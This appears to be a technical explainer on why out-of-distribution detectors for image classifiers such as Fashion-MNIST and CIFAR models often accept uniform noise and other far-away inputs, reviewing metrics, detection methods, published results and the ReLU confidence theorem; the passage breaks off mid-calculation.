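# Why out-of-distribution detectors fail on uniform noise and other far-away inputs

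## What out-of-distribution detection is and how noise inputs test it

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of deciding whether an input to a machine-learning model comes from the same source as the model's training data. Inputs from that source are in-distribution (ID), and all others are out-of-distribution (OOD). Detection is needed because an ordinary image classifier always picks one of the classes it was trained on. A clothing classifier given a photograph of a dog still labels it as a garment, often with high probability. An OOD detector rejects such inputs before anyone acts on the answer. Depending on the application, a human may then step in, or the system may move to a safe state or give no prediction (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023, *In or Out?*).

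Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) coined the term "out-of-distribution (OOD) detection" in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, according to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021). In *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) found that detection tended to get harder as natural OOD images grew statistically closer to the training images. This is roughly what one would expect, since inputs unlike the training data should be easy to reject. Yet some detectors accept images of pure noise that no person would confuse with the training data, and researchers disagree about why.

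### From an image to a score

Much of the evidence comes from small datasets such as Fashion-MNIST. Xiao, Rasul and Vollgraf (2017) built it from the online retailer Zalando's product photographs, inverting their brightness so that each garment appears light on a dark background. It contains 70,000 grey images of 28 by 28 pixels, with 7,000 in each of ten classes: T-shirts and tops, trousers, pullovers, dresses, coats, sandals, shirts, sneakers, bags and ankle boots. Classifiers are trained on 60,000 images and tested on the other 10,000, a split that *Machine learning development for quantum computing and neutrino physics* (2026) still uses.

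The classifier receives an image of an ankle boot as a list of 784 numbers, one per pixel, which researchers usually rescale to run from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Each layer of the network computes weighted sums of the numbers it receives and passes them through a simple nonlinear function. The outputs of the second-to-last layer are called features, often a few hundred numbers that summarise the image. The final layer turns the features into ten class scores, called logits.

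Suppose the boot gets a logit of 8 for ankle boot, 5 for sneaker, 4 for sandal and 0 for each of the other seven classes. The softmax function raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of all ten, so the resulting probabilities add up to 1. Since e⁸ is about 2,981 and the sum is about 3,191, "ankle boot" gets a probability of 0.93.

A detector also needs a score that should be high for familiar inputs and a threshold below which it rejects an input. Engineers can set the threshold using only ID images, by convention at the value that accepts 95% of them. Detection methods differ in the score they use.

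Hendrycks and Gimpel used the largest softmax probability, which is 0.93 for the boot. Newer methods are still compared against this baseline, and Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) note in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that it still tends to match the best results on current benchmarks.

ODIN, Liang and colleagues' method, changes the softmax confidence in two ways. It divides every logit by a constant T, the temperature, before the softmax. At T = 1000, all ten probabilities are close to 0.1 (the boot's largest is 0.1006), and the small differences that remain depend on how far the top logit is above the average logit. ODIN also shifts every pixel by a tiny amount in the direction that raises the score, because this tended to raise the scores of ID images more than those of OOD images. Liang and colleagues tuned both settings on 1,000 held-out images from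 each OOD dataset, which a deployed detector would not have, although they report that the choice of tuning images did not appear to matter.

The energy score keeps something that softmax throws away. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, define the energy of an input x with logits f₁(x) to f_K(x) as

E(x) = −T · log( exp(f₁(x)/T) + … + exp(f_K(x)/T) )

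and use −E(x) as the score. With T = 1 the boot scores log 3,191, or 8.07. Now subtract 5 from all ten of its logits. The softmax confidence stays at 0.93, since softmax depends only on differences between logits, but the energy score drops to 3.07. Liu and colleagues give a real case from a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. A CIFAR-10 image and a photograph of a house number had softmax confidences of 1.0 and 0.99, while their energy scores were 11.19 and 7.11. Energy is still a common ingredient. *TriScore* (2026) combines it with other signals, after correcting for the fact that some classes get larger logits than others on ID data regardless of the evidence in a given image.

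The Mahalanobis detector works on features instead of logits. One records the features of the training images, averages them within each class to get the class means μ_c, and computes a covariance matrix Σ that describes how features vary around those means. The score of an input with features h is then

s(x) = −min over c of (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

which is minus the squared distance to the nearest class mean. Dividing by the covariance makes a deviation count for more in directions where the training features hardly vary. The version in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) also adds a small perturbation to the input and combines scores from several layers; many later comparisons use only the last layer of features.

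Other detectors use a generative model instead of a classifier. The model learns a probability density p(x) over images, and the detector rejects images with a low density, or likelihood. Liu and colleagues call this a natural choice but cite earlier evidence that it is unreliable with deep networks, which can give OOD images a higher likelihood than ID ones.

### Near, far and noise inputs

Near-OOD inputs closely resemble the training data, and far-OOD inputs look nothing like it. For a Fashion-MNIST classifier, a glove photographed in the same studio and stored in the same 28-by-28 format would be near-OOD, and television static would be far-OOD. The boundary is loose, so a handwritten digit, which is also light on dark and 28 by 28, could be classed as either.

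Uniform noise is the simplest far-OOD input. Each pixel is drawn independently, with all values between 0 and 1 equally likely. The images are similar to one another because the random values average out over 784 pixels, giving about 19 in 20 images a mean brightness between 0.48 and 0.52. A detector that accepts one of them will probably accept most of them. Some experiments use Gaussian noise, whose pixel values follow a bell curve. Liang and colleagues use a curve with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1, then clip the values to between 0 and 1, which makes roughly three in ten pixels fully black and as many fully white.

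Neighbouring pixels usually have similar values in a photograph, but not in either of these kinds of noise. Smoothing the noise removes that difference. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) made half of their noise images from uniform noise and half by shuffling the pixels of training images. They blurred all of them with a Gaussian filter (standard deviation 1.0 to 2.5 pixels), then stretched the values to fill the range from 0 to 1 again because blurring reduces contrast.

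Hein and colleagues also made adversarial noise. They started from a smoothed noise image and took 200 small steps, each in a direction that raised the classifier's largest class probability, while keeping every pixel within 0.3 of its starting value. The resulting image still shares no visible structure with the training images. Rejecting adversarial noise is a much harder test for a detector than rejecting random draws, though a hardware fault is unlikely to produce such an image.

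Cruder failures do happen by accident. In *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications*, Ceccarelli and Secci (2020) list how each part of a vehicle camera can fail. A faulty shutter can yield frames from entirely black to entirely white. Ice or dirt can cover the lens. Water inside the camera can leave images without any content, an electrical overload can corrupt them, and a failed noise-reduction step passes sensor noise on to the driving software. Ceccarelli and Secci lacked the data to rate the risk of each fault, so their list doesn't show how often each one occurs. They note that an all-black or all-white frame is easy to detect, and engineers would reasonably add a check for one. A half-covered lens or a very noisy frame is harder to detect.

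Pure uniform noise is a poor imitation of most of these faults. It is mainly useful for diagnosis, because nobody disputes that a detector should reject it. The right answer is less clear for natural images. Bitterwolf and colleagues inspected 400 random images from each of several popular OOD test sets for ImageNet, a large photograph collection whose standard version has 1,000 classes. In three of the sets, more than half of the images showed an object from one of those classes, so a detector that accepted them was often correct but was scored as wrong. Noise avoids this problem because it contains no objects. Bitterwolf and colleagues also built a set of simple synthetic images, which they call OOD unit tests, to accompany their cleaned-up photographs.

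### Measuring detection

Suppose a Fashion-MNIST classifier gives these softmax confidences to five garments and five noise images (the numbers are invented):

| Input | Softmax confidence |
|---|---|
| Garments | 0.99, 0.97, 0.95, 0.90, 0.60 |
| Noise images | 0.98, 0.92, 0.85, 0.80, 0.40 |

The AUROC is the probability that a random ID input scores as more familiar than a random OOD input. Computing it here means comparing each garment with each noise image, which gives 25 pairs. The garment at 0.99 outranks all five noise images, those at 0.97 and 0.95 outrank four each, the one at 0.90 outranks three, and the one at 0.60 outranks one. The total is 17 of 25 pairs, so the AUROC is 68% (a tie would count as half a pair). Guessing gives 50%, a perfect detector reaches 100%, and anything below 50% means the detector tends to score OOD inputs as more familiar than ID inputs.

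AUROC doesn't depend on a particular threshold, but a detector needs one to decide which inputs to accept. A threshold of 0.90 accepts four of the five garments and two of the five noise images (40%). Lowering it to 0.60 accepts all five garments, but also four of the five noise images (80%). FPR95 is the share of noise accepted at the threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs, so lower values are better. Measuring it requires a reasonably large test set.

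If the noise scores were instead 0.80, 0.80, 0.79, 0.79 and 0.77, their average would still be 0.79. Four garments would now score higher than every noise image, so the AUROC would rise to 80%. At the threshold of 0.60, however, the detector would accept all five noise images instead of four. Bunched scores like these are plausible for uniform noise because the images are so alike, and they would explain an odd result in Liang and colleagues' experiments. For one network trained on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs, softmax confidence had an AUROC of 84.1% on uniform noise and an FPR95 of 98.2%. Those two numbers are consistent with nearly all the noise scoring just above the least confident 5% of the real images and below most of the others.

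The example also shows why average confidence on noise is a bad measure of detection, which depends on where the noise scores fall relative to the ID scores. If every garment scored above 0.999, noise at 0.99 would be perfectly detectable. Hendrycks and Gimpel's CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 classifiers both gave Gaussian noise an average confidence of 77%, yet the AUROC was 97% for CIFAR-10 and 88% for CIFAR-100. This is probably because confidence on real images is lower when there are 100 classes to choose from. In the networks that Hein and colleagues trained, average confidence was 95% on CIFAR-10 test images and 75% on CIFAR-100 test images.

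### Early reports of confident predictions on noise

The problem became widely known through images that an algorithm generated to cause it. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) started from uniform random pixels, changed some at random, kept the changes that raised a classifier's confidence in some class, and repeated this over many generations. With a network trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, fewer than 50 generations produced images that looked like static but that the network classified as digits with 99.99% confidence. The same procedure worked much less well on an ImageNet network. After 20,000 generations, the median confidence was about 22%, and only 45 of the 1,000 classes had an image at 99% or more. A second procedure, which favoured regular patterns over independent pixels, reached a median confidence of 88%.

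These fooling images are closer to adversarial noise than to random noise. They show that a search can find confident mistakes far from the training data, but not how a classifier treats unoptimised noise.

Hendrycks and Gimpel tested that directly with a small fully connected MNIST classifier, which gave Gaussian noise an average confidence of 91%. That figure became a standard citation. For example, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Training Confidence-Calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples*, repeat it as the confidence that such networks often have on "random noise". The result is weaker than it sounds, because the AUROC on the same Gaussian noise was 90%, so most of the noise still scored below most of the digits. On uniform noise, the same network had an average confidence of 83% and an AUROC of 99%.

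Lee and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier in the ordinary way and tested how well its softmax confidence separated real photographs from Gaussian noise. The AUROC was 10.2%, which means that when a photograph was compared with a noise image, the noise received the higher confidence about nine times out of ten.

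## How often detectors accept uniform noise, on Fashion-MNIST and other datasets

Lee and colleagues' AUROC of 10.2% is an extreme case. Other classifiers reject almost all noise, and their success depends on the training data, the score, the kind of noise and even the training run. Fashion-MNIST classifiers are not especially bad at rejecting noise. In a comparison of ten methods, all ranked uniform noise below the great majority of garment images.

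### Ten methods on uniform noise

Meinke and Hein (2019) made that comparison in *Towards Neural Networks That Provably Know When They Don't Know*, using classifiers trained on five datasets. For MNIST they used LeNet, a small convolutional network from the 1990s. For the others they used ResNet18, an 18-layer network, except for two methods that ran on an older design called VGG. Liang and colleagues had tuned detectors separately for each OOD set, but Meinke and Hein tuned every method once, on 80 Million Tiny Images, a large collection of small photographs, so no method had settings fitted to noise.

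Softmax confidence, ODIN and the Mahalanobis detector all compute their scores from an ordinary classifier. Monte Carlo dropout runs the network seven times on the same image, switching off random activations each time, and scores how much the outputs vary. A deep ensemble averages the class probabilities of five networks. Evidential learning replaces the softmax and the usual training loss with alternatives meant to give better uncertainty estimates.

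The remaining four methods train the classifier to be unsure about OOD examples. In the GAN method, a second network generates the examples during training. Outlier exposure takes them from Tiny Images. ACET does too, but alters them to raise the classifier's confidence before training on them. CCU, Meinke and Hein's own method, adds explicit density models of the ID and OOD data. The table gives each method's AUROC on uniform noise, in percent. SVHN is a dataset of photographed house numbers.

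| Method | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 95.2 | 96.9 | 96.8 | 96.8 | 93.3 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 87.9 | 93.3 | 93.1 | 81.0 | 62.0 |
| Evidential learning | 99.9 | 95.6 | 96.5 | 89.9 | 29.8 |
| Deep ensemble | 97.9 | 98.3 | 95.6 | 96.6 | 36.6 |
| GAN | 99.9 | 93.2 | 100.0 | 73.0 | 100.0 |
| ODIN | 98.2 | 98.8 | 97.9 | 98.8 | 93.5 |
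| Mahalanobis | 100.0 | 99.1 | 97.8 | 100.0 | 94.3 |
| ACET | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Outlier exposure | 100.0 | 97.6 | 100.0 | 98.8 | 99.1 |
| CCU | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

On Fashion-MNIST, every method scored at least 93%. Softmax confidence also detected noise at least as well as natural images, with an AUROC of 96.9% on uniform noise, 96.7% on handwritten digits and 91.0% on CIFAR-10 photographs converted to greyscale.

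An AUROC alone doesn't determine how much noise gets through at a working threshold, and Meinke and Hein did not report FPR95. It does set limits, though. At the threshold that accepts 95% of garments, every accepted noise image scores higher than the 5% of garments that the detector rejects. If the detector accepts a share f of the noise, then noise must outscore garments in at least 0.05 × f of all pairs. Noise outscores garments in a share 1 − AUROC of pairs, so

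f ≤ (1 − AUROC) / 0.05

For softmax confidence on Fashion-MNIST, the formula gives 0.031 / 0.05, so the detector accepted at most 62% of the noise. The limit is 48% for outlier exposure, 34% for the ensemble, 24% for ODIN and 18% for the Mahalanobis detector. ACET and CCU accepted almost nothing. Six of the ten methods must therefore have rejected most of the noise. The formula gives no useful limit for Monte Carlo dropout or the GAN method because their AUROCs are below 95%.

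The true shares could be far from these limits, because uniform noise images tend to get similar scores. If they all got the same score, an AUROC of 96.9% would mean that the noise scored above 3.1% of the garments. That is below the 95% threshold, so the detector would reject all of it. With dropout's 93.3%, the noise would score above 6.7% of the garments, and the detector would accept all of it. So a gap of less than four points could determine whether a detector rejects all of the noise or accepts all of it.

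The CIFAR-100 results are easier to interpret because the AUROCs of the ensemble (36.6%) and evidential learning (29.8%) are both well below chance. A rejected noise image can outscore at most 5% of the photographs, so AUROCs this low mean that the ensemble accepted at least 61% of the noise and evidential learning at least 68%.

Both methods did much better on images that look more like CIFAR-100 than noise does. On house numbers, the ensemble had an AUROC of 83.2% and evidential learning had 80.4%, compared with 78.8% for softmax confidence. So detection did not simply get easier as inputs became less like the training data. The ensemble's weaker result on noise may not be due to averaging five networks. Meinke and Hein also trained its members on slightly perturbed images meant to raise their loss, which they did not do for the ordinary classifier, and the comparison doesn't separate the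 two changes.

Monte Carlo dropout was worse than plain softmax confidence on all five datasets. This may be partly because it used a VGG network, which misclassified 45.3% of CIFAR-100 test images with dropout, while the ordinary ResNet18 misclassified 23.3%. But a poor classifier can still reject noise. The GAN method also used VGG and misclassified 43.8% of CIFAR-100 test images, but it separated uniform noise from CIFAR-100 perfectly. On CIFAR-10, where it made far fewer classification errors, its AUROC on noise was only 73.0%.

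These results are for randomly drawn noise. Most of the methods failed when Meinke and Hein instead searched near each noise image for an input with a high score.

### Smoothed noise and ordinary training

A detector might reject uniform noise only because its neighbouring pixels are unrelated. Hein and colleagues had earlier tested ordinary classifiers on smoothed noise, which lacks this cue. They trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights that is known to reduce overconfidence, so these networks should be less prone to the problem than networks trained without it. All values are in percent:

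| Training data | Mean confidence, test images | Mean confidence, smoothed noise | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.1 | 46.3 | 99.8 | 0.0 |
| SVHN | 98.0 | 72.0 | 94.3 | 32.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.9 | 82.5 | 82.7 | 81.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.1 | 61.4 | 67.2 | 92.8 |

The MNIST classifier rejected all the noise at the 95% threshold, while the CIFAR-10 classifier accepted four-fifths of it. The CIFAR-100 classifier accepted even more, although its average confidence on noise was lower.

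For both CIFAR classifiers, smoothed noise was harder to detect than any of the four sets of natural photographs in the same test. The CIFAR-10 network's AUROC was between 85.0% and 87.2% on house numbers, CIFAR-100 images, classrooms and ImageNet photographs, and 82.7% on noise. That is a small difference, but it goes in the wrong direction, since CIFAR-100 images are near-OOD for this network and smoothed noise is far-OOD. (When Hein and colleagues trained the same kind of network on smoothed noise as well, its confidence on new samples of that noise fell to the minimum.)

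Meinke and Hein also tested smoothed noise, and on CIFAR-10 softmax confidence reached an AUROC of 96.5%, well above the earlier figure of 82.7%. They made all of their noise from shuffled test images, whereas half of the earlier noise came from uniform noise. Their classifier also had a lower test error, 5.6% compared with 8.9%. Nobody has isolated which difference mattered, so neither AUROC should be taken as typical of CIFAR-10 classifiers on noise.

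In Meinke and Hein's experiments, switching from uniform to smoothed noise made a large difference on some datasets and hardly any on others. For softmax confidence on Fashion-MNIST, the AUROC was 97.3% on smoothed noise, almost the same as on uniform noise. On CIFAR-100, it fell from 93.3% on uniform noise to 73.4% on smoothed noise. ODIN's AUROC on SVHN also fell, from 97.9% to 82.7%, but the CIFAR-100 ensemble's rose from 36.6% to 67.5%. Smoothing therefore doesn't always make noise harder to detect, and a detector that does well on one kind of noise may fail on another.

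Average confidence also varies with the type of noise. In *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020), the most confident MNIST model averaged 79.6% confidence on uniform noise, close to the 83% that Hendrycks and Gimpel had measured but far above the 46.3% that Hein and colleagues found for smoothed noise. The order was reversed for SVHN, where the most confident model averaged 40.5% on uniform noise and Hein and colleagues found 72.0% on smoothed noise. These papers used different networks, so the type of noise may not fully explain the differences.

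### Pixels outside the normal range

All the noise so far has had pixel values between 0 and 1. *Posterior Network* (Charpentier, Zügner and Günnemann, 2020) includes a much more extreme test, with values that no valid image could have. It uses images from other datasets without the usual division by 255, a step a programmer could also forget, so pixel values run from 0 to 255. The paper calls this test "OODom", for out-of-domain. These inputs are not noise, but they are far from the training data because their pixel values are up to 255 times the normal maximum.

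Charpentier and colleagues expected any reasonable model to detect such images but found that many did not. They measured detection with the area under the precision-recall curve (AUC-PR). Precision is the share of accepted images that are ID, and recall is the share of ID images that the detector accepts. AUC-PR averages precision over all levels of recall. A perfect detector gets 100%, but the score for guessing depends on the share of test images that are ID, so AUC-PR values from different tests are hard to compare.

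Comparing the same images with and without rescaling avoids that difficulty. Charpentier and colleagues trained models on MNIST and tested them on handwritten Japanese characters. With rescaled pixels, an ensemble had an AUC-PR of 97.1% and a dropout network 94.0%. With unscaled pixels, the scores fell to 41.7% and 31.6%. They also tested a Prior Network, a classifier that outputs how much evidence it has for its prediction, which they had trained to output no evidence for uniform noise between 0 and 1. Its score fell from 60.8% to 9.4%, the lowest of the three.

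*Natural Posterior Network* (2021) repeats the test with Fashion-MNIST models, averaging over five training runs. An ordinary network, scored by how evenly it spread probability over the classes, had an AUC-PR of 32.8%. If the test had equal numbers of ID and OOD images, guessing would give 50%, and the worst possible detector, which ranks every OOD image as more familiar than every garment, would get 1 − log 2, or about 31%. So the ordinary network probably ranked nearly all the unscaled images as more familiar than nearly all the garments.

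The ensemble's AUC-PR was 37.3% when the score was based on the averaged class probabilities, but 82.9% when it was based on how much the networks disagreed about the predicted class. For dropout, the corresponding values were 40.0% and 90.9%. The outputs of both methods therefore contained the information needed to reject most of these inputs, but averaging the probabilities hid it. Disagreement was less useful for MNIST models, where it gave an AUC-PR of 66.5% for the ensemble and 74.1% for dropout.

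Posterior Network and its successor, Natural Posterior Network, scored about 100% on this test for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. Both networks fit a density model to the training features and assign little evidence to inputs whose features have low density.

An ordinary Fashion-MNIST classifier ranked uniform noise within the normal range below almost all garments, while another ordinary classifier ranked unscaled images above them. Results from Hein and colleagues suggest how large inputs must be for this to happen. They multiplied uniform noise by increasing constants until ordinary networks reached 99.9% confidence. The median factor was only 1.5 for MNIST, 8.1 for CIFAR-10, 9.9 for CIFAR-100 and 28.1 for SVHN, all far below the factor of 255 for unscaled images.

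Unscaled pixels aren't much of a practical threat for images, since a one-line check of the pixel range would catch them. Other data may have no natural limits. Charpentier and colleagues also tested tables of measurements, such as electric currents in a motor, which they rescaled using the smallest and largest values in the training set. A new reading can fall outside that range without any programming error, and they found that the competing methods performed worse on such data.

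### Variation between training runs

Meinke and Hein reported a single AUROC for each combination of method and dataset. *The Effect of Optimization Methods on the Robustness of Out-of-Distribution Detection Approaches* (Abdelzad, Czarnecki and Salay, 2020) suggests that testing one network may not be enough. They trained the same small convolutional network on Fashion-MNIST with seven different optimisers, the algorithms that adjust a network's weights during training. The classifiers had similar accuracies, from 95.6% to 97.1%, but the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC on uniform noise varied between them by more than competing detection methods usually differ.

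The ranking of the methods also changed with the optimiser. The Mahalanobis detector rejected uniform noise much better than softmax confidence did under plain stochastic gradient descent, but worse under the Adamax optimiser. Abdelzad and colleagues applied the Mahalanobis score to the logits instead of the features, so the usual version may be less unstable. Their reported accuracies are also surprisingly high for a network with only two convolutional layers, given that Meinke and Hein's much larger ResNet18 reached 95.2%.

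Changing only the random initial weights can also affect how well a detector works. Abdelzad and colleagues trained five Fashion-MNIST networks, all with the Adam optimiser, and used softmax confidence to separate garments from handwritten digits. The AUROC ranged from 64.1% to 74.1%. Five MNIST networks trained in the same way were much more consistent on uniform noise, with an average AUROC of 98.4% and a standard deviation of 0.8 points. They accepted an average of 3.4% of the noise at the 95% threshold.

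Differences between research groups can be larger still. Abdelzad and colleagues' Fashion-MNIST networks had an average softmax AUROC of 66.5% on handwritten digits across all seven optimisers. Meinke and Hein reported 96.7% for the same score and datasets. The two groups used different networks and training procedures, but both would describe their result as the performance of softmax confidence on Fashion-MNIST.

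Gaps of one or two points in Meinke and Hein's table are therefore weak evidence that one method is better than another. On CIFAR-100, the ensemble was 57 points behind softmax confidence, which is harder to attribute to an unlucky run. Still, only repeated training could show how often an ensemble fails this badly.

Abdelzad and colleagues looked for a property of the trained networks that would predict which of them detect OOD inputs well. Classification accuracy was not a strong predictor, and they found no pattern in statistical tests on the networks' features. One of their hypotheses was that each detection method needs particular conditions, which only some optimisers produce. The Mahalanobis detector, for instance, is based on the assumption that the features of each class follow a bell-shaped distribution, which ordinary training does not ensure.

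## The first explanation: ReLU networks grow more confident with distance

Hein and colleagues attribute confident predictions on far-away inputs to the classifier's architecture. They proved that multiplying an input by a large enough number makes almost any ReLU network certain of one class. If this is the cause, better training on ordinary data or adjusting the class probabilities afterwards won't remove the problem. The proof fits the poor results on unscaled images, but it is much less clear whether the proof explains failures on uniform noise, because those pixels stay between 0 and 1.

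### Linear regions

A ReLU, or rectified linear unit, outputs its input if that input is positive and outputs zero otherwise. For any given image, each hidden unit is therefore either on, passing its value along unchanged, or off. Once the on/off pattern is fixed, the rest of the network is a chain of weighted sums, which collapses into a single one:

f(z) = Vz + b

Here f(z) is the list of logits for the input z, V is a matrix with one row of weights per class, and b is a list of constants. A different on/off pattern gives a different V and b.

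All the inputs that share an on/off pattern form a linear region. Each hidden unit adds one flat boundary between the inputs that turn it on and those that turn it off, and a region is the set of points on particular sides of these boundaries. Every region is therefore convex, meaning that a straight line between two of its points stays inside it. A network with N hidden units has at most 2ᴺ on/off patterns, so the number of regions is finite, though it can be very large. Convolutions, residual connections and pooling preserve this structure. So does batch normalisation, which only applies a fixed scale and shift after training.

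*Computing Linear Regions in Neural Networks with Skip Connections* (2025) plots every region of some small trained networks, which gives an idea of where the boundaries end up. On two of its tasks, the regions of a five-layer network resembled the patterns in the training data, and the regions of a two-layer network resembled them in less detail.

Multiplying every pixel of an image x by a number a gives the image ax. As a increases from zero, ax moves along a straight line that starts at the all-black image. The line cannot leave a region and return to it, because each region is convex and would also contain the stretch in between. Since there are finitely many regions, the line must stay in one region beyond some value of a. From there on, every logit changes at a constant rate as a increases.

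This argument doesn't determine how large *a* has to be. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) found in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* that it can be quite small. They trained ReLU networks to reproduce simple mathematical functions, then fitted straight lines to the predictions outside the training range. The lines accounted for more than 99% of the variation in every case, so the predictions became almost linear a short distance from the training data. They also proved a version of this result, but only for infinitely wide two-layer networks trained with squared loss, and neither the experiments nor the proof covered image classifiers.

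### The theorem and its proof

The theorem's only condition is that V has no two identical rows in any region. Then for almost every input x, there is a class k whose softmax probability at ax approaches 1 as a grows. "Almost every" means that the exceptions have zero volume, so a random noise image has zero probability of being one.

The proof takes four steps:

1. Beyond some value of a, the line stays in one region, with a fixed V and b. The logit of class j is then a(vⱼ · x) + bⱼ, where vⱼ is the row of V for that class. It changes at the rate vⱼ · x.
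2. Let k be the class with the highest rate. Two classes i and j can tie only if (vᵢ − vⱼ) · x = 0. Since the rows differ, this equation describes a flat surface with no volume, and there are finitely many such surfaces. For almost every x, then, k is unique.
3. The gap between the logits of k and any other class j is a(vₖ − vⱼ) · x + bₖ − bⱼ. The number multiplying a is positive, so the gap grows without limit, whatever the constants are.
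4. The softmax probability of k is 1 / (1 + the sum of e^(−gap) over all other classes). Every term in that sum shrinks to zero, so the probability approaches 1.

Hein and colleagues call the condition very weak. If two rows were identical, the corresponding two logits would differ by the same amount everywhere in a region, which the paper considers hardly imaginable in a normally trained network unless its output is constant. A violation would also affect only the points in that region.

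The conclusion doesn't hold for every kind of classifier. In radial basis function networks, for instance, the class probabilities become nearly equal far from the data.

### A two-class example

Suppose a network distinguishes bags from boots and has one hidden unit. At position a along a line through some image x, the unit outputs max(0, a − 2). The logit for "bag" is half that output, and the logit for "boot" is always 0. The gap between the logits is therefore 0 up to a = 2 and 0.5a − 1 beyond it. The confidence is 1 / (1 + e^(−gap)).

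| Scale a | Logit gap | Confidence in "bag" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 4 | 1 | 73% |
| 10 | 4 | 98% |
| 20 | 9 | 99.99% |

The network has only extended a straight line to a = 20, where there is no more evidence for a bag than at a = 4.

Temperature scaling, which divides the logits by a constant T, makes the line less steep. With T = 1000, as in ODIN, confidence still reaches 99.99%, but only at a scale of about 18,000. The change doesn't help a detector separate the meaningless input at a = 20 from a real photograph of a bag. If the photograph has a logit gap of 3, or 95% confidence, its confidence falls to 50.1% at T = 1000, while that of the meaningless input falls to 50.2%, so the meaningless input still ranks higher. With more than two classes, a new temperature can change the order of some inputs, but no fixed temperature stops the gap from growing. ODIN's other step doesn't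 help either, as Hein and colleagues point out, because it shifts the pixels in the direction that raises confidence.

### Extreme values in a single input, and other scores

A single extreme input value can be enough to make a ReLU network highly confident. In *Know Your Limits*, Ulmer and Cinà (2020) adapted the proof to the case where one input grows and the others stay fixed. The logits then change at the rates given by one column of V, and the network grows more confident in the class with the largest entry. The proof requires that V has no zeros and that the column has no repeated values. In one network they trained on a two-dimensional toy dataset, V contained a zero at about 6% of the plotted points. The result matters most for tables of measurements. For example, a blood test recorded in the wrong unit could make a classifier highly confident in a diagnosis even if the rest of the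 patient's record is ordinary.

Ulmer and Cinà also proved that, for ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout, four common scores (softmax confidence, entropy, variance between networks and mutual information) settle at fixed values as the input grows. For an ensemble, the fixed value need not indicate certainty. If three of five networks become certain of "coat" and two of "bag", the average confidence stays at 60% however far the input moves. A detector might reject such an input, but only because the networks happened to disagree.

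The theorem has different consequences for scores that don't use softmax. The energy score roughly follows the largest logit, so it rises without limit if that logit is growing and falls if all the logits are decreasing. The features also change at constant rates along the line. Unless all those rates are zero, the squared distance from every class mean eventually grows with the square of a, so the Mahalanobis detector should do well. This agrees with the near-perfect results on unscaled images of Posterior Network, which also works on features.

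### Multiplying noise by a constant

Hein and colleagues designed their experiment with multiplied noise as a test of the theorem, and each median factor comes from 10,000 trials.

Two later papers multiplied noise by a fixed factor and measured detection. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) used a factor of 2,000 and also tried temperature scaling, with the temperature that best fitted held-out ID images. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (Rashid, Hacker and colleagues, 2023) used a factor of 10,000 and included Fashion-MNIST. The AUROC and FPR95 values are in percent.

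| Training data | Median factor for 99.9% confidence | AUROC at 2,000× | AUROC at 2,000× with temperature scaling | FPR95 at 10,000× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.5 | 0.1 | 6.8 | 100.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST | not tested | not tested | not tested | 100.0 |
| SVHN | 28.1 | 11.9 | 11.0 | 99.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.1 | 10.9 | 10.0 | 100.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 9.9 | 2.8 | 2.6 | 100.0 |

So an ordinary Fashion-MNIST classifier accepted every one of these inputs at the usual threshold in all five training runs. Temperature scaling made almost no difference except on MNIST, and even there the AUROC was still far below chance.

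The starting point doesn't matter much either. Rashid and colleagues also moved noise images a distance of 10,000 in random directions instead of directly away from the all-black image. The networks accepted at least 99.7% of the resulting inputs on every dataset.

So the theorem describes real networks well, at least for very large inputs, but none of these inputs is a valid image. Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem requires unbounded inputs and so doesn't directly apply to images, whose pixels have a fixed range. To test whether the effect persists within that range, they clipped the enlarged noise images, setting every pixel value above 1 to 1. Confidence stayed above 95% on 98.7% of the clipped images for MNIST, 99.8% for CIFAR-100 and 99.9% for both SVHN and CIFAR-10.

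These are valid images that no person would confuse with the training data, and the networks are confident about nearly all of them. But they are no longer uniform noise. At the median factor for SVHN, clipping sets about 96% of the values to 1, which leaves an almost white image with a few darker specks. The share is about 90% for CIFAR-100, 88% for CIFAR-10 and 33% for MNIST. Clipping also moves an image off the straight line, so the theorem no longer applies. The experiment is better evidence that the networks are overconfident on overexposed images than it is of the proposed mechanism.

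It also measured confidence rather than detection. A confidence-based detector would easily accept a noise image with 95% confidence as a CIFAR-100 photograph, since real ones average 75%. On MNIST, where real digits average 99%, it might still reject the image.

### Uniform noise is not far enough away

How far along the line is ordinary uniform noise? The length of an image, in the sense that matters for the theorem, is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values. A value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 has an average square of 1/3, so a noise image of 784 pixels has a typical length of

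√(784 × 1/3) ≈ 16.2

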